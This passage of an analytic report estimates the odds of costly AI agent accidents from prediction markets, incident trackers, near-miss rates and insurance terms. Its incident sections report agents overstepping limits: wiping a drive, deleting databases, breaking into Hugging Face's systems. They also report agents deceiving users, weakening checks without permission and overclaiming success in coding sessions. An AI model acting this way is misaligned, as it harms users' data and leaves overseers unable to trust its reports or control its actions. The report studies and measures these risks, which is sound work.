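| Manifold, loss of control above $100 million | 36% | 33%, or 10% to 63% across the three tail indexes |
| Manifold, $1 billion or 100 deaths | 16% to 27%, depending on the year | About 10% |
| Manifold, major company | 29% | About 10% |
| LEAP, experts, to the end of 2031 | 3% | 0.3%, or 0.01% to 3% across the three tail indexes |

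The close match in the first row is partly a coincidence. The loss-of-control market covers AI systems other than agents, which should raise its price, but it requires public documentation by the end of 2026, which should lower it. If only half the losses above $100 million became public in time, the calculated chance of a Yes from agent accidents alone would fall from 33% to 18%.

In the second row, an 18% chance in 2026 corresponds to about 0.2 expected events, compared with about 0.1 for the calculated 10%. Deaths, AI-led attacks and accidents involving other advanced AI would explain the gap if together they add as many qualifying events as agents' financial accidents do.

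That explanation doesn't work for the major-company market, which excludes attacks and doesn't count deaths. Its traders may have expected many more incidents, or a heavier tail. With a tail index of 0.7, the number of million-dollar incidents would have to be about 42 a year, instead of ten, to give a 29% chance. With ten incidents, the tail index would have to be about 0.5, at the heavy end of the range from related fields. The rule about market value and the small number of traders could each explain part of the difference. Because only seven people set the price, it is not a good reason to raise the calculated figure.

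LEAP's yearly 3% is about ten times the calculated chance of a $100 billion agent accident. The 50-death threshold and the inclusion of attacks and military systems could explain the whole difference. Growth in the use of agents could also narrow the gap over a longer period. With a tail index of 0.7, million-dollar incidents would have to average about 125 a year, 12.5 times the illustrative number, for there to be a 62% chance of an agent accident above $100 billion by 2050. That average is possible over 24 years. However, few companies could lose $100 billion, so nearly all accidents that large would have to involve many victims.

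The experts' median answers on timing imply a yearly risk of about 3% until 2031, 5% from 2031 to 2035, and 4% from 2035 to 2050. This suggests that they do not expect the risk to keep rising with use. If AI use grows many times over, a roughly steady yearly risk means that the risk per task falls sharply. An analyst who projects current incident rates onto future use is therefore more pessimistic than the median expert.

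Most forecasts have only one threshold, so few directly show what forecasters believe about the tail. An exception is a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini about the damage AI systems will cause within any three-day period. In December 2025, prices in Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* implied a 15% chance of more than $1 billion or 1,000 deaths, and a 5% chance of more than $100 billion or 100,000 deaths. These probabilities correspond to a tail index of about 0.25, which means a far heavier tail than those estimated for cyber or banking losses.

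Only three people had traded in that market, and the top four brackets were each priced at 5% or 6%, so those prices may reflect a lack of trading more than traders' beliefs. The most likely outcome, at 64%, was less than $100 million or 100 deaths, but the expected value was $142 billion or 142,000 deaths, almost all of it from the top bracket.

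## Which early signs should change the forecast

Large losses are too rare to show quickly whether the risk is changing. If one million-dollar agent incident became public each year and the rate then doubled, the difference would typically take about 12 years of records on each side of the change to reach statistical significance. Leading indicators, such as near misses or the share of agents that can make payments, show a change sooner. Many of them also shift with press attention and new reporting rules, so an analyst has to decide how much weight to give each one.

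### The likelihood ratio

The strength of a sign depends on how much more probable it is if the true rate is high than if it is low:

likelihood ratio = P(sign, if the rate is high) / P(sign, if the rate is low)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. Suppose million-dollar incidents happen 10 times a year at the low rate, as in the earlier illustrative case, and 50 times a year at the high rate. An analyst gives the high rate a 20% chance, so its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Reports of near misses then double. If the analyst thinks a doubling had a 60% chance at the high rate and a 20% chance at the low rate, the analyst multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2, or 3. This raises them to 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

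If press attention explains most of the increase, a doubling would have been almost as likely at the low rate, say 50% compared with 60% at the high rate. The likelihood ratio is then 60/50, or 1.2, and the probability of the high rate rises only from 20% to 23%.

An early sign has a smaller effect on the forecast of a very large loss. With a tail index of 0.7, the yearly chance of a billion-dollar accident is 33% at the high rate and 7.6% at the low one. The analyst's weighted average is 13% before the sign appears. The sign raises it to 18% if the likelihood ratio is 3, but leaves it at 13%, after rounding, if the ratio is 1.2.

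The absence of a sign is also evidence. If near-miss reports have a 60% chance of doubling if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, then a failure to double has a likelihood ratio of 40/80, or 0.5, which lowers a prior probability of 20% to 11%. Gamma-Poisson updating applies the same logic to counts of losses, and likelihood ratios apply it to other signs.

Ratios from independent signs multiply, so two signs with a ratio of 3 would raise the 20% to 69%. Signs about AI incidents are often far from independent. In August 2026, the OECD monitor added *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), a news story about another group's count. An analyst who treated the story and the count as separate evidence would count the same events twice.

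### What users report on X

That count comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British research organization whose observatory collects reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026, *Scheming in the wild*) searched X for posts that mentioned AI, mentioned either a problem or a strong reaction, and included a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They collected about 3.4 million posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. One language model discarded 94.6% of these, and a stronger one scored the rest from 0 to 9. The 895 posts that scored at least 5 described 698 separate incidents.

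The score mainly reflects how convincing the evidence is, although the top scores also require more serious behavior, so it can't be used to measure cost. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score of 5, one had an 8 and none had a 9. On a test set of 52 posts, the model agreed with the human reviewers about as well as they agreed with each other.

Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. In one exception, Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's entire drive, including years of photographs, after being asked to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also include the AWS outage linked to the coding tool Kiro, and say it lasted 13 hours. They acknowledge that misunderstood instructions may explain the worst cases better than any hidden goal. That distinction matters for research on deceptive AI, but it doesn't change how much a deleted database costs a company.

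Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and general complaints about AI by 1.3. This is fairly good evidence that the increase was not just more talk about misbehaving AI. But it doesn't show that incidents became more frequent per task, because the researchers didn't measure how much people used agents, and several new agent products came out during those months.

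The observatory's later figures are less alarming than they look. It logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June total, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). But the earlier study had already found 319 in the 32 days to March 12. Unless the observatory changed its method, July was not far above the March level, and much of the doubling was due to a low June count. The reported number of weekly Codex users grew about sixfold between March and July, so reports per user probably fell.

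Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 cases for 2026, most of them posted by software developers. Agents that pay invoices or handle insurance claims are probably underrepresented, since their users are less likely to post screenshots and may have to keep them confidential. If the count doubled again, a ratio of about 1.2 would be appropriate.

### METR's graded incidents

The evaluation group METR grades severity more carefully but collects far fewer cases. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests of models' abilities, 24 from public documents (21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its models) and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous.

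Each incident gets one grade for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and one for deception. Both scales have four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. They range from staying within the task, through subverting routine security or monitoring, to resisting people who are actively investigating the agent or trying to shut it down. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs, so ordinary monitoring could have caught all 44.

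That last finding is mildly reassuring about cost, because early detection limits damage. But METR could grade only the cases that it or the companies had noticed and were willing to share. METR collected the incidents for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which states that the four participating companies could redact private information or withdraw without public notice.

The number 44 is also a poor indicator of change. METR picked its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gives the total as 44 after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the list doesn't grow with each new event. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If it uses the same method, a shift toward higher grades would be more informative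 than a longer list.

### Incidents during testing, and new disclosure demands

In the summer of 2026, several developers and a government institute reported that models being tested had taken unauthorized actions against real systems. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has a scale for such events. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines Level 1 as signs seen only in research, and Level 2 as isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. The think tank's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the summer's events at Level 2.

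The scale is useful for separating laboratory findings from events in the field, but a move to Level 2 should hardly change a forecast of costs. As use grows, a few isolated incidents are almost certain whether the underlying rate is high or low, so the ratio is close to 1. Tests also often run with safeguards switched off, so they don't resemble a wholesaler's accounting system. Test results are more relevant to the developers, since OpenAI's review of its own agents is the only agent incident known to have cost more than $1 million.

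A larger number appeared in September. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behavior. We can't tell whether this is a high rate or a very low one without knowing how many tasks the companies searched. If there were 50,000 episodes in a billion tasks, the rate would be one in 20,000. Most of the episodes might also have harmed nobody.

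Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force said in October that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force then put an official in charge of designing the reporting process. If developers comply, recorded incidents will rise in 2027 even if agents behave as before. Analysts should keep these disclosures in a separate series, as they should with those required by law in the EU and California.

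### Whether near misses predict disasters

Near misses are an appealing indicator because they are so common. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare tracking minor incidents to aviation, where reports of near misses reveal weaknesses before a crash. The idea is much older than AI and has a mixed record.

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for the American insurer Travelers, published a ratio based on industrial accident files. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 similar ones caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

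Critics have attacked both the data and that conclusion. The safety consultant Fred Manuele pointed out that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's files no longer exist, and that Heinrich changed his description of it between editions of his book. Serious accidents also often have different causes from minor ones, so a drop in slips and falls doesn't show that the pressure in a distillation tower is under control. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe.

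Near misses are better evidence when they share a mechanism with the disaster being forecast. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Eighteen months later, the same combination led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

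The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has looked for precursors to reactor core damage since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. For each event at a plant, analysts enter whatever failed into a model of that plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also fail and let the core be damaged. An event is a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002 inspectors found that acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse. The program put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand.

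The same method would work for agents. The table uses invented figures for near misses at a large group of companies.

| Near miss | Number a year | Chance that it would have cost over $1 million | Expected costly incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a live database, and staff restore it | 200 | 2.5% (no usable backup, 5%, and a long enough outage, 50%) | 5 |
| Agent pays a supplier twice, and the supplier returns the money | 2,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 |
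| Agent emails the wrong colleague | 20,000 | 0.0001% | 0.02 |

Database deletions make up less than 1% of these near misses but 96% of the expected costly incidents, so a raw count of near misses, like Heinrich's ratio, would be misleading. If misdirected emails doubled, the count would rise by 90% and the expected number of costly incidents by less than half a percent. If deletions doubled instead, the expected number would nearly double, while the count would rise by about 1%.

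The probabilities are much harder to estimate for companies than for nuclear plants, which have detailed risk models and must report their failures. Safeguards can also fail together. At PocketOS, the hosting company kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, according to AI Eng Simplified (2026), so one command made both inaccessible. Multiplying the chance of a deletion by a separate chance of losing the backup would have greatly underestimated the risk.

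### Near misses per session

A rate is a much more useful indicator than another count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to grade about 8,600 real coding sessions for weakening checks or reviews without permission and for claiming more success than the agent had achieved. A case was severe if the behavior was blatant or had significant consequences, such as an action that is hard to undo or unreviewed code going straight into a live product.

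| Sessions | Severe weakening of checks | Severe overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| Public collection of coding sessions | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Staff of Transluce, the research group that ran the study | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

These rates do not measure harm, because a blatant false claim counts as severe even if it costs nothing. The gap between the two groups is also larger than any change an analyst would expect within a year, so a new survey of different users could show a twentyfold rise or fall even if the agents had not changed. If the survey were repeated on the same kinds of users, however, the measure would respond quickly to changes in the agents. The first figure represents about 95 sessions, enough for a second survey of the same size to detect a rise of about 30%.

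Such surveys cover only coding. For other work, Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database modeled on the one NASA runs for pilots and air traffic controllers.

### Indicators of exposure, frequency and severity

The table compares the main candidates. Several have no regular published series, so the latest value is often a single observation.

| Indicator | Latest value | Delay | What can distort it | Input it moves |
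|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write access: agents that can change live systems or make payments | No public count | None, since access comes before harm | Companies grant access that agents never use | Exposure and severity |
| Actions without human approval | More than 40% of experienced Claude Code users' sessions run without approvals | Weeks | Careless approval looks like supervision | Frequency |
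| Repeat-failure tests: harm when a new model meets hazards from past incidents | 12% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Weeks after a model's release | Developers train on the tests, or models recognize them | Frequency |
| Severe near misses per session | About 2% in public coding sessions | Months | Changes in users or definitions | Frequency |
| Recovery time after a failure | 13 hours at AWS, about 30 hours at PocketOS | Known only after a failure, unless companies run drills | Only the worst cases become public | Severity |
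| Dependence on a few providers | Three providers have over 80% of business deployments | Months | Different products hide the same model | Severity, through shared failures |
| Insurers' terms | More exclusions, with published limits of $25 million and $50 million | Up to a year | Competition and unclear wording | Frequency and severity |
| Public incident counts | More than 300 user reports in July 2026 | Days to months | Attention and disclosure rules | Mostly reporting |

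Data on agents' write access would probably be the most valuable addition to the evidence, because an agent that can't change anything important can't cause a large accident. The few facts available come from AI developers. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* relays METR's findings that these developers' agents often have the same permissions as employees, and that METR knew of no developer with strict rules on human oversight. AI developers are likely to be ahead of a typical wholesaler, so their practices show where other companies may be heading rather than where they are now. A survey should also ask about limits. If each agent can pay at most $10,000 a day, 1,000 such agents add a lot of exposure but little chance of a million-dollar loss at any one company.

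Tests on new models are the most timely sign because developers can run them before release. Wang and colleagues' replications would work well for this. However, a good result on the published ones could just mean that the developer trained its model on them, so testers should keep some unpublished.

Recovery time affects how severe incidents are more than how often they happen, and an untested backup is weak evidence that recovery will be quick. Agents may also slow recovery. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects some companies to let agents respond first to outages. Hochstein argues that the agents will fix many outages but will one day make a complicated failure worse before anyone steps in, and that staff may then have to stop agents from repeatedly applying the wrong repair. This is an engineer's prediction, not yet supported by data, but the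 AWS outage of October 2025 does show that automation can leave a system in a state that only people can repair. A useful figure would be the share of companies that have restored a live system from backup in the past year with their agents switched off.

Dependence on a few providers is already high and changes slowly, so it belongs in the starting estimate. A better sign of danger would be a small shared failure, such as one model update that caused minor data loss at several companies in the same week.

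### What insurers' terms reveal

Insurance terms are an imperfect indicator of the risk from agents. Insurers have a reason to judge that risk accurately, because they lose money if they are wrong, and according to Trout and colleagues, a growing number are excluding AI from their policies. But most of insurers' exposure to agents is "silent", meaning that existing cyber and liability policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so insurers may have to pay for risks they never priced.

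An insurance exclusion is a weak sign of a high accident rate. Insurers would also add one if they expected few losses but couldn't estimate them, or if they only wanted clearer wording. They might also be responding to lawsuits. US consumers filed about 800 AI-related suits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, and many of these probably had nothing to do with agents. A likelihood ratio of about 1.2 seems fair.

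Insurers may not know much more about AI risk than their customers do. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reported mature governance of autonomous agents. They also describe the risk as largely unpriced, so there is little price history to study.

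Insurance premiums will become more informative once insurers have paid some claims. If premiums then rise for the same cover at companies whose use of agents hasn't changed, that would suggest insurers expect higher losses, though a single large claim or a shortage of insurers could also cause the rise.

### Sizes of the updates

Recorded losses are the most direct evidence, but how much they should change the forecast depends on the share of incidents that becomes public. If one in ten does, the high rate of 50 incidents a year would produce an average of five recorded incidents a year, and the low rate of ten would produce one. The chance of recording at least three in a year is 88% at the high rate and 8% at the low rate, a ratio of 11. If new disclosure rules made three in ten public, the low rate would also produce three in an average year, and the ratio would fall to 1.7. The table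 uses a ratio of 4 as a compromise between the two.

The ratios below are judgments, not measurements. Each one adjusts the chance that the high rate defined above, rather than the low one, is correct. That chance starts at 20%, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If two signs could have the same cause, such as a recorded loss and the price rise that follows it, an analyst should use only the stronger one.

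| Observation | Direction | Ratio (judgment) | Chance of a high rate, from 20% | Result that would count against a rising rate (ratio, judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three recorded agent incidents above $1 million in a year | Up | 4 | 50% | None in a year, with disclosure at least as good as now (0.4) |
| New leading models do harm in over 40% of replicated incidents without an attacker, up from 20% to 31% | Up | 3 | 43% | Under 10%, including on unpublished replications (0.5) |
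| Severe near misses per session double among the same kinds of users | Up | 3 | 43% | The rate halves (0.4) |
| The share of companies whose agents can change live systems or pay without approval doubles | Up | 2 | 33% | Payment caps and delayed deletion become standard (0.6) |
| Insurers raise the price of unchanged cover by half after paying agent claims | Up | 2 | 33% | Insurers offer higher limits at the same price (0.7) |
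| CLTR's monthly count doubles | Slightly up | 1.2 | 23% | The count falls while the use of agents keeps growing (0.8) |
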